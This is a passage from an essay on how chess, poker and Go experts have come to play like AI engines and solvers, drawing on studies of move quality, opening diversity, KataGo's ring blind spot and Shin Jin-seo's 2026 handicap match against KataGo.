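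In one of their examples of what was left, White's natural move is to place a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then moves it back to e3. This appears to waste a move. But the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but the grandmaster did not find the idea of doing so to prepare this kind of sacrifice.

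Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then saw the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters got better on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

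This is stronger evidence of convergence than anything in the tournament records. The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have been recalling moves, and the score measured how often their unaided choices agreed with the AI's. But only four grandmasters took part, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. They also acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, in which case they learned a general hint about the test rather than the particular concepts. The grandmasters were not retested later, so whether the change lasted is unknown.

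The scoring rule matters most for the question of independence. AlphaZero is stronger than any human, and its move is probably better in nearly all these positions. But if a grandmaster had learned a mistaken preference from it, the study would have counted that as a success. To test whether the grandmasters also learned when not to follow AlphaZero, researchers would need puzzles in which its usual idea fails.

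### Chess960

Some players have responded to memorised openings by changing the game. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced a version now known as Chess960, in which a random draw decides where the pieces on each side's back row begin. The bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which allows 960 starting positions. Organisers usually make the draw shortly before play, so players have no time to memorise much. The International Chess Federation recognised an official Chess960 world championship in 2019.

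Other proposals change the rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* tested several changes, including a ban on castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. The ban removes the main line of the Berlin Defence, which requires White to castle, and players would have to rebuild much of their opening knowledge.

Chess960 would also be useful for research, because it separates memory from judgment. If players match an engine more often than their predecessors did, but only in ordinary chess and mainly in the opening, they have probably memorised its moves. If the match rate has also risen in Chess960, among players of equal strength, they have absorbed something more general, such as a greater willingness to push the edge pawns. Reviewing AI systems is nearly always more like Chess960, because the cases a reviewer judges are seldom identical to those she has seen.

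### What a poker solver computes

Poker players hide their cards, so a player who always bets with strong hands and never with weak ones becomes easy to beat. A good strategy has to mix its actions, and a solver works out the proportions. It looks for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even in the long run whatever the opponent does, if the players alternate seats and we ignore the casino's fee. Poker players say that such a strategy cannot be exploited.

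The standard illustration is a bet the size of the pot. There is $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. Ann bets $100. She holds either a hand that is certain to win or a bluff that is certain to lose if Bob calls, and Bob can't tell which. If he calls, he risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus her bet. Let *b* be the share of Ann's betting hands that are bluffs. Bob's average gain from calling is

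200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

which is zero when *b* is one third. If Ann bluffs more often than that, Bob profits by always calling. If she bluffs less often, he should always fold, and her winning hands earn nothing extra.

A bluff wins Ann $100 when Bob folds and costs her $100 when he calls. If he calls a share *d* of the time, a bluff earns her 100(1 − d) − 100d on average, which is zero when *d* is one half. At equilibrium, then, one third of Ann's betting hands are bluffs and Bob calls half the time. For a bet of *B* into a pot of *P*, the share of bluffs is B/(P + 2B) and the share of calls is P/(P + B). If Ann bets half the pot, a quarter of her betting hands are bluffs and Bob calls two thirds of the time.

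The equilibrium is safe, but it isn't always the most profitable way to play. Suppose Bob is timid and folds 60% of the time. Each bluff then earns Ann $20 on average, so she would do best to bluff with every losing hand. If she keeps bluffs to one third of her bets, she collects an average of $100 per bet whether Bob calls or folds, so she gains nothing from his timidity. But if she starts bluffing constantly and Bob notices, he can call every time and take her money. A professional who knows the solver's answer may still have a good reason to depart from it.

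Real poker is too large to solve with this kind of algebra. In 2015, researchers in Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had solved a two-player version of Texas hold 'em with capped bets, as Amii's *How AI Changed Poker* recounts. Commercial solvers handle one situation at a time. The user enters the cards each player might hold and the bet sizes to allow, and the program adjusts both players' strategies against each other until neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

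### Whether professionals play like solvers

The evidence that professionals now bluff and call closer to the frequencies solvers recommend is mostly testimony. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*, the former professional Liv Boeree recalls that poker changed from a "fuzzy art to a hard science". The article describes advanced players studying with the solver PioSOLVER and memorising what to do in simple, common situations. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, repeats a press report that the best players' advantage over those who are only quite good has narrowed considerably. None of these sources measures how often players bluff or call.

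The professional poker player Galfond writes in *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* that many of his peers are experts in solver strategy and believe it is the key to success, but that he rarely tries to play it himself. He still recommends studying with solvers. A player like him may have thoroughly absorbed the reasoning behind solver strategy yet bluff at quite different rates from the solver because he is responding to a particular opponent. His bluffing frequency would then understate the solver's influence on him.

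Hand histories, the records that online poker sites keep, could partly settle whether professionals have come to play more like solvers. Researchers could measure how often professionals folded to a bet on the last round before and after solvers became common, and compare both rates with what a solver recommends in the same situations. Bluffs are harder to count because a player whose bluff succeeds doesn't have to show the cards. A single fold or bluff would reveal little, because a solver may recommend, for example, calling half the time with a given hand, so that both calling and folding are consistent with its advice.

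Cheating makes the online records harder to interpret. Card Player, a poker magazine, reports that major sites have banned several well-known professionals for consulting solvers during play, and that modern platforms compare users' solver queries with the hands they played. A player who looks up the answer in the middle of a hand will match the solver very well, but by deferring to it rather than by judging the hand independently.

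### An equilibrium and an estimate

The two kinds of program also differ in how well their errors can be measured. A solver approximates something mathematicians have defined exactly. In a two-player game, researchers can measure its error by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win against its strategy. In chess, every position is in principle a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, but nobody can compute which unless very few pieces are left. The engine's score is a best estimate that may change when the engine searches longer or its developers release a new version.

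A stronger engine can therefore identify an older one's mistakes, which lets researchers check whether players share them. They could find positions that a popular engine of the 1990s misjudged, according to today's engines, and test whether players who trained with it made mistakes there more often than equally strong players of earlier decades. A general gain in skill would make those errors less common, so an increase would be good evidence that players had learned the engine's faults along with its strengths. Gaessler and Piezunka's data already contain millions of moves from that era, but they measured the quality of the moves and did not test whether players' mistakes resembled an engine's.

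With solvers, shared errors are more likely to come from the assumptions people enter. If most professionals study with the same few bet sizes, they may all be unprepared for an opponent who bets an unusual amount, even though the solver's arithmetic is correct. Also, with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will break even, so a professional who relies on the two-player guarantee there is applying the solver's answer to a game it wasn't computed for.

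## Go players' moves after AlphaGo

Chess engines overtook people gradually, so it is hard to tell when they began to change how experts play. Go programs overtook people within about two years. In 2015 the programs professionals could buy still played like amateurs, so professionals could learn little from them. By the end of 2017 anyone could download a free program stronger than any human. Researchers can therefore compare the moves professionals played before and after, which, as in chess, they chose without a program's help.

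Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player removes an opposing group from the board by surrounding it completely. Each player tries to enclose more of the board than the other. Black goes first, so White receives a few extra points.

Play usually begins in the corners, where the edges of the board help to enclose territory. Over centuries, players worked out standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that give both sides about equal results. Suppose Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. White can invade at the 3-3 point, closer to the corner, and take the territory there while Black builds a wall facing the middle. Professionals used to think this exchange favored Black early in the game. AlphaGo and its successors often invade the corner early, and professionals now do so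 too.

### From AlphaGo to free engines

Michelle Kim tells AlphaGo's history in a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, which Griffin (2026) reproduces as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from human games and then had it play millions of games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 a newer version defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Later that year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

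*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) notes that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600. This estimate is rough because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs.

DeepMind described AlphaGo's methods in a scientific article but did not release the program. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore dates the change in professionals' training to February 2017, when the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his publicly available program Leela to use similar methods. Leela Zero, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, followed within months. KataGo, which most South Korean professionals now use, came later. These engines show the chance of winning after each candidate move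 and mark the best one in blue, so players call it the "blue spot".

DeepMind built a Go program because Go was hard for computers, and Pascutto built one to learn how the new methods worked. Neither was responding to requests from professionals or to a change in how they played. If professionals' moves changed soon after the engines arrived, the engines are therefore a likely cause.

### Scoring 5.8 million moves

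Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one she actually played. The researchers' *decision quality index* is

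quality = 100 − (win rate after the AI's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in percent. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 52% chance if she plays its choice and 49% after the move she made. Her move scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97. KataGo's own choice would have scored 100, and a different move that left her with 51.8% would have scored 99.8. The index works much like centipawn loss in chess, but it measures a mistake by the chance of winning it costs.

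The researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from AI mainly in the opening. Move quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In one of their models, moves improved by 0.60 percentage points on average, excluding the move in each game that first made it different from every earlier game on record. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who played as before, she would be about 18 percentage points better off by move 60.

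The European champion Fan Hui had a similar experience. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that he lost five private games to AlphaGo a few months before Lee's match. He said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking rose steeply.

A drawback of the index for studying convergence is that it measures closeness to KataGo as well as quality, since KataGo determines which move scores 100. If players learned from their engines to overrate certain moves, and KataGo overrated them too, their scores would rise. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had also improved, so professionals were doing more than copying its first choices. But KataGo scored those remaining moves too, so this test can't reveal mistakes that players and KataGo share.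 Most of the rise is probably real improvement, because KataGo is so much stronger than any human. To confirm that, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations, such as who won.

### Who improved, and how

Choi and colleagues (2021) used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. Before Leela's update in February 2017, a professional's move gave her a winning chance that was, on average, 2.47 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement became smaller as the researchers included later moves.

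Players improved largely by making fewer and smaller mistakes. The researchers counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning was at least 10 percentage points lower than after her previous move. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and the worst single drop in a game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Players used to replay a finished game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. In an interview that the researchers quote, the South Korean player Shin Jin-seo, now ranked first in the world, said such discussions had become almost meaningless because the engine shows how much each move hurt a player's chances. The engine's feedback is more accurate than a colleague's, but the discussions also exposed players to people who judged the position differently. Sawyer, the retired British meteorologist, similarly regretted that forecasters no longer met to discuss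 the weather map.

Choi and colleagues compared countries to check that professionals weren't improving for some reason other than AI. AlphaGo played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and Google searches suggest that Japan was much less interested (though they are an odd measure for China, where Google is blocked). Before 2017, players in the three countries made moves of similar quality. Afterwards, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players did. Japanese players could download the same engines, so the comparison probably understates the engines' effect.

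Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and their chance of winning a game rose by about 3 percentage points. The rise in wins is the best evidence that players actually got better, because a win over another person doesn't depend on how Leela Zero rates the moves. Some of the gain could have come without engines, since over five years young professionals tend to improve and older ones to decline. But the two groups' move quality had followed similar trends before Leela's update, so ageing is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

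### Fewer corner patterns

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, used professional games from 2003 to 2021 to study whether players now choose the same moves as one another, which is a separate question from whether their moves have improved. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and calculated how often players used each pattern.

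For about 15 years before Leela's update, the four most common patterns together made up between 8% and 13% of those played. Soon afterwards, the top four at that point made up 37%. New patterns had quickly replaced the old favourites. One that had almost never appeared before 2017 became the most common, and soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played.

The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares. If players used 200 patterns equally often, each would have a share of 0.005 and the index would be

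200 × 0.005² = 0.005

If professionals played 20 patterns equally often, the index would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The actual index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so variety fell as much as if they had gone from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The strongest players changed most. In 2003, the ten leading patterns made up about 4% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and about 2% of those played by the bottom tenth. By 2021, they made up 67% and 53%. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at working out why an engine's pattern is good. These players may also just spend more time with engines. Shin Jin-seo, for example, studies with KataGo for most of his waking hours before a match.

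This is strong evidence of convergence in the choice of openings. The players chose their moves without an engine's help, the earlier games provide a baseline, and the change lasted for years. An engine also rated the new patterns as better balanced between the two sides than the old ones, so players had moved toward what engines recommend. The study had no comparison group, but opening choices had been stable for so long that another cause would have had to appear at almost exactly the same time.

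Professionals also came to play more like one another, as well as more like the engine. If engines misjudge a leading pattern, the error will now appear in many more games than when players used a wider variety. But players can prepare corner patterns at home. The researchers found that professionals spent less time on these patterns than before and more on later moves, as one would expect if they were recalling prepared sequences.

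### First moves since 1600

Go openings had become less varied long before AlphaGo. Beheim studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at Black's first move and White's reply. After allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 possible pairs, but only 256 appear in the record, and eight of them account for 90% of games.

He measured the variety of openings with entropy, converted into the number of equally popular openings that would be just as varied. That number is 11.1 for the whole record. It reached 25.7 in one short period before 1945, when young Japanese professionals were experimenting with radical new openings. It fell after the war, recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, and then declined to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee.

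Beheim links the later decline to cheaper travel and the internet, which merged many small groups of players into a few large ones where everyone can quickly learn what everyone else considers best. A respected person can also influence play much as an engine does. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable record of wins. It soon vanished from professional play.

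AlphaGo's arrival coincided with a moderate rise in the variety of first moves. Beheim also found that the year-to-year change in the mix of openings peaked in 2018 and then returned to about its earlier level, so he calls AI's effect on openings modest and short-lived. That is true of the first two moves, but they reveal little about what players do next. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves show less variety in the AI era among games where Black and White start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners. This is closer to what Choi and colleagues found. The growth of the internet can't easily explain their result, because the corner patterns were no more concentrated in 2016 than in 2003.

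Beheim also argues that people and engines found the main families of openings independently, much as AlphaZero and human masters did with the Berlin Defence in chess. Engines such as AlphaGo Zero never studied human games, yet professionals who learned from engines kept the families of openings they already had. The argument is plausible but indirect, because he excluded games played by engines and didn't compare their openings with people's. If he is right, the engines' influence didn't cause some of the agreement between professionals and engines.

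### How openings can be both newer and more alike

Shin and colleagues concluded that AI made professionals more inventive, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues' conclusion. In each game, they identified the novel move, the first one that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. Their novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose novel move is the 10th scores 50, and one whose novel move is the 15th scores 45.

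As the database grows, a game has to go on longer before it becomes unique, and the novelty index had been falling slowly for decades. After 2016 and 2017 it rose sharply. The novel moves also got better. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves before the engines arrived, and about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

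The two findings are compatible because novelty is measured against earlier games, and diversity against other games from the same period. A move that no professional played before 2016 is novel, but if engines recommend it and most professionals are playing it by 2018, it also makes their openings more alike.

Another difference is that the novelty index follows the whole board, while Choi and colleagues looked at one corner. If professionals used only ten patterns in each corner, they could combine them across the four corners in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways, and in many more by playing the moves in different orders. Two players could therefore produce a game unlike any before it from the same few patterns everyone else uses.

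Shin and colleagues tested whether players had taken their novel sequences from engines. They added 600,000 moves from games that an engine played against itself, treated them as if they had come before the engines' release, and recalculated which human sequences were new. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were probably not reproducing whole openings from the engine's games. They could still have copied patterns in a single corner, because a familiar corner pattern combined with different moves elsewhere would count as a new sequence.

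They also found that novelty rose among novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, which is better evidence that people explored for themselves. Some of these moves may have been another engine's first choice or KataGo's second, but others were probably the players' own ideas. The engines may have encouraged professionals to question old rules and experiment, even as most of them settled on the same corner patterns.

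### How often professionals match the engine

Shin Jin-seo plays so much like an AI that fans call him "Shintelligence". Griffin cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is Korean for Go), which found that his moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study.

Without the same figures from before 2016, the league's figures can't show how much of the agreement comes from studying with AI. Professionals have always chosen many of the moves that engines prefer, because some moves are plainly best. The 40% match rate that Shin and colleagues found covers games since 1950, most of them played before any strong engine existed. That rate is higher than the league's, probably because it counts only the first 60 moves, where good play is easier to learn. Shin Jin-seo might also match the engine more often than his rivals simply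 because he is stronger.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at positions where the engine rates several moves almost equally. A player who had only become stronger would have no reason to prefer the engine's first choice over an equally good alternative. If professionals now pick the first choice in such positions more often than they did before 2016, they have learned to favor the engine's choices as well as to play better.

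### What players say they have gained and lost

Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. He had learned Go as an art, he told Kim, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Ke Jie complained in 2021 that seeing the same openings again and again was tiring and painful. Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game often match AI's suggestions, though this is testimony rather than a count. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Shin and colleagues' finding that 99% of openings are unique by move 21, unless players mean that they follow the engine's advice in positions that differ from game to game.

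Shin Jin-seo is more positive. He beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, and afterwards, in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he agreed that everyone is coming closer to playing like AI. He said that leading players have memorised most of the "blue spots", the moves the engine recommends, but that the best results go to those who adapt what they have learned and make it their own. In the finals of world tournaments, players work hard to keep opponents from predicting their moves. They have a reason not to follow the engine too closely, because their opponents have studied the same recommendations and can prepare for them.

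The engines have also given more players access to good training. For decades, ambitious players learned from top professionals and from practice games in circles that were mostly male and hard for women to enter. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go studies at Myongji University in South Korea, told Kim that women can now get much of that training from AI. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young, the only woman taking part, won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs.

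Kim Chae-young says the engines also changed how she sees her opponents. The top male players used to seem invincible to her, but when she analysed their games with AI, she found that they made mistakes too. Her account suggests that using an engine can make a player more willing to question human authorities, even though she relies on the engine to find their mistakes.

These successes fit Nam's explanation, but two players are too few to show that women as a group gained more than men. The 2025 data Choi and colleagues assembled include each player's gender and yearly ranking, so researchers could check whether women rose faster after 2017 than before.

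## Whether Go players understand the moves they took from AI

A professional who plays a corner pattern learned from an engine may understand why each move is good, or may only remember that the engine plays it. Either way, the game record looks the same until the opponent plays an unexpected move. This matters to anyone who checks an AI's work, because a person who has only memorised an answer can't tell when it stops being right.

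In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale argues that professionals have mostly memorised the moves they took from AI. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60 and plays the rest from memory. On this reading of the data, professionals' moves improved only up to move 60, although later moves usually decide the game. If professionals understood the engines' patterns, they should also handle the positions that follow better than they used to.

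### How far into the game the improvement reaches

The claim about move 60 appears to rest on *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), which used Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals. After Leela Zero's release, players did better on moves 1 to 50 but not on moves 51 to 140. The study counted each player's moves separately, so a player's 50th move is roughly the 100th on the board. The improvement therefore covered almost half of the average game, which lasted 216 moves.

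This weakens the case that players only memorised the engines' moves. By tuesdaybornwhale's own account, the corners begin to affect one another after move 60 and positions become too complex to recall. If players also improved between moves 60 and 100, they probably did so by judging positions better. The second half of the game still counts against the view that the engines made professionals better all round.

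A later version of the study of games from 2015 to 2019 points the same way. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared players under 27 with older ones, who probably used engines less. Over the first 30 moves of a game, the younger players' improvement was larger by 0.203 percentage points of winning chance per move. Over the first 180 moves it was larger by only 0.050. That second figure includes the first 30 moves, so the difference for moves 31 to 180 alone is about

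(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

or a tenth of the difference in the opening. The calculation is rough, because some games end before move 180, and it misses any improvement that both age groups shared.

Players may have improved mainly in the opening because that is the easiest part of the game to learn from an engine. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions are too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn much from them. Choi and colleagues point out that an almost empty board allows so many moves that players used to rely on convention, which left the engines a lot to correct. Under either explanation, a professional could understand everything she learned about openings and still find little she could use in the engine's later moves, so a lack of improvement later in the game doesn't show that she memorised the openings without understanding them.

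The measure may also hide some improvement. Tuesdaybornwhale notes that when White's compensation for moving second drops from 7.5 points to 6.5, an engine's estimate of White's chances on an empty board falls from 60% to 44%. One point can therefore change the estimated chance of winning by 16 percentage points in a close game, but it changes almost nothing once a player is far ahead. If professionals now play better openings, more of their games may still be close at move 120, and a one-point mistake would then lower their estimated chances more than it did when one side was already winning. They could be making fewer late mistakes without the average loss changing. KataGo also estimates the score in points, so researchers could check this by counting points lost, which none of these studies did.

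Game results are also consistent with players having improved after the opening. In the later version of Choi and colleagues' paper, improvement in younger players' first 30 moves statistically accounted for only about 19% of the rise in their chance of winning. Some of the rest may come from better play after move 30. But move quality is a noisy measure, and the noise would also make the opening look less important than it was.

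### Copying a pattern and knowing when to leave it

Shin and colleagues (2023) tested whether memorisation explained the players' improvement. They largely rejected that explanation because players had also improved after a game became unlike any earlier one, and on moves that differed from the engine's first choice. The essayist Henrik Karlsson attributes about 60% of the improvement to those differing moves and concludes that players weren't imitating mechanically.

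Tuesdaybornwhale objects that such moves can still come from memory. One of the writer's practice games became unique at move 7, but every move up to move 36 was one the player had memorised for that part of the board. Also, a position early in the game often has more than ten moves that are about equally good, and experts know roughly how the engine rates them. A player who chooses the engine's fourth-ranked move may therefore be relying on memory as much as one who chooses its first. These objections seem right, so the tests can't separate moves players recalled from moves they worked out, but this doesn't show that players lack understanding.

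Choi and colleagues' results suggest some copying. The share of moves matching Leela Zero's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, but the share matching any of its top five rose only 1.8 points more. Some younger players seem to have switched from another of its top five moves to its first choice.

The timing of the improvement is better evidence for understanding. Shin and colleagues found that although professionals could study AlphaGo's games after March 2016, their moves barely improved until Leela Zero came out in October 2017. Leela Zero also showed players the other moves it had evaluated and how it predicted play would continue, which the records of AlphaGo's games did not. Professionals doing military service, who had little access to engines, hardly improved over the same period, though they also played few tournaments.

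The researchers conclude that players needed to see the AI's reasoning. Karlsson suspects instead that a free engine let people absorb huge numbers of examples without thinking about reasons. A Go player who replied to him described a more active way of studying. The engine suggests a move that seems to have an obvious answer, so the player enters that answer, watches the engine refute it, and finds out which nearby stone made the refutation work. Someone who studies like this learns when the move is good and when it isn't, but the archives don't show how many professionals study this way.

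Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026, thinks engines taught the best players that they can abandon any standard sequence partway through, depending on the rest of the board. He also thinks professionals now rely more on principles than on long sequences. This is one teacher's impression, but researchers could test it by looking at games in which an opponent left a popular engine pattern with a slightly bad move. They could check whether professionals now punish such moves more reliably than their predecessors punished departures from the old patterns.

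### Using an engine to catch engine users

Amateurs who cheat online can be badly mistaken about what they have learned. Tuesdaybornwhale describes an acquaintance who had reached the top rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made him stronger. It was clear from his games that he had used an engine in every one. In tuesdaybornwhale's experience, such players believe they are still choosing their own moves even though they nearly always play the engine's top suggestion.

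The same writer, who has taught at an online Go school, noticed a related problem among people who try to catch cheats. They usually check a suspicious game with their own engine. Once they have seen its analysis, its moves start to look natural, so they decide a human could easily have found them and underestimate the chance of cheating. This is one teacher's testimony, and it doesn't include how many cases there were or how often the checkers were wrong. The checkers are deferring to an engine they can see, so the testimony may be weak evidence of what they would think without it. But it is a clear example of a check that fails because the checker consults the same kind of program that produced the moves. A checker could guard against this by marking the moves that look inhuman before opening the engine.

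### KataGo's blind spot

The best way to find out whether players share an engine's errors is to look at positions it gets badly wrong. KataGo had a striking weakness of this kind. In Go, the empty points next to a group of connected stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) explains how a strong amateur could exploit KataGo's misjudgment of liberties:

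1. Build a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory.
2. Let KataGo surround it, and surround KataGo's stones in turn, so that they form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside.
3. Fill the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere.

In positions that even a weak human player could have won, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it lost the entire ring. By then it was far too late to save the stones.

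David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a likely explanation in reply to that article. In each layer of the program's neural network, a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network probably passes a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, so five might become ten or fifteen. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. When he edited a position to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared.

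He estimated that large rings in danger of capture arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, which helps explain why KataGo hadn't learned to count them. Tony Wang and colleagues exposed the flaw by training another program solely to beat KataGo. The program could consult KataGo's network about any position, and it practised against weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones. It eventually won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet one of the researchers, a weak amateur, could beat the new program. In early 2023 their colleague Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the program's method to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero himself.

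Wu found that two other engines, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also misjudged these positions. Someone who had checked KataGo's evaluation with a second engine would probably have got the same wrong answer.

By early 2023, Wu was starting a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, KataGo's judgment of many such positions had changed sharply, although some kinds were harder for it to learn. Morse told Lantz that the obvious versions of the attack no longer work. More training or a different network can stop a known attack, but researchers have kept finding new ones.

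A player who learned mainly from KataGo would probably notice that a ring was in danger if she counted its liberties herself, since players learn to count early on and don't do it by KataGo's method. Copying KataGo's corner patterns wouldn't teach her to miss the danger. But she might not bother to count if she had grown used to accepting its estimates and saw that it gave a 99% chance of winning. She might also have studied with it for years without meeting such a ring.

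The studies of professionals' moves can't answer the question, because the engines that scored the moves had the same blind spot. None of the research described here tested players on ring positions, but a test would be simple. Researchers could show these positions to heavy KataGo users and to equally strong players who learned before 2016, and ask both groups which stones are in danger. They could then repeat the test with KataGo's estimate on the screen, to separate what players believe from what they accept when they can see the estimate.

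At least one heavy user of KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, disagrees with some of its moves. According to Morse, Shin sometimes says in his commentaries that a move KataGo recommends is an error and names a better one. Morse doesn't say how often Shin turns out to be right.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin chose two stones because no human can win an even game, while three would have made him the favourite. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that he had five hours a game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

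KataGo opened the first game by approaching a corner from an unusual distance. Shin Jin-seo thought the move was about a point worse than normal, but he told reporters that it made a month of preparation "useless". He held his lead until around move 103, then lost a fight and later resigned. As Morse tells it, Shin Jin-seo blamed his state of mind. He had taken the odd move as a sign that KataGo was trying to trick him, played too cautiously, and then overcompensated. The loss otherwise looks like the failure tuesdaybornwhale would predict, in which a slightly bad but unfamiliar move defeats a player who relies on memory.

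Memory helped Shin Jin-seo in the second game. KataGo invaded a corner, and play followed a long, complicated sequence that professionals had learned from AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits KataGo with starting the sequence, while International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin chose the more complex version of it. The two players made 53 moves in under six minutes and settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less open area in which to catch up. Morse explains that KataGo chooses moves without allowing for an opponent who has memorised the answers, so it overestimated how hard the sequence would be for Shin.

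After that, memorised corner patterns could no longer guide him. At move 102 he cut a large white group in two and started the kind of fight he had said he would avoid. His winning chances dipped to 89% at one point, but he won by 4.5 points.

In the third game KataGo opened differently, and Shin Jin-seo concentrated on territory. He won by 11.5 points, so he gave back only about seven of the 18 he started with. Morse thinks he gave up some of those points deliberately to simplify the position. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says that KataGo's weakness may be that it is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when behind. The organisers had also toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games, and hope to use stronger ones next year.

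*The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, on the website Live in the Future, claims he won by abandoning AI-like play and quotes him as saying he lost easily when he "simply copied AI moves". The quotation is second-hand, and the claim doesn't account for the AI sequence he used in the second game. His wins seem to have depended on both what he had memorised and his own judgment, including of how KataGo would behave.

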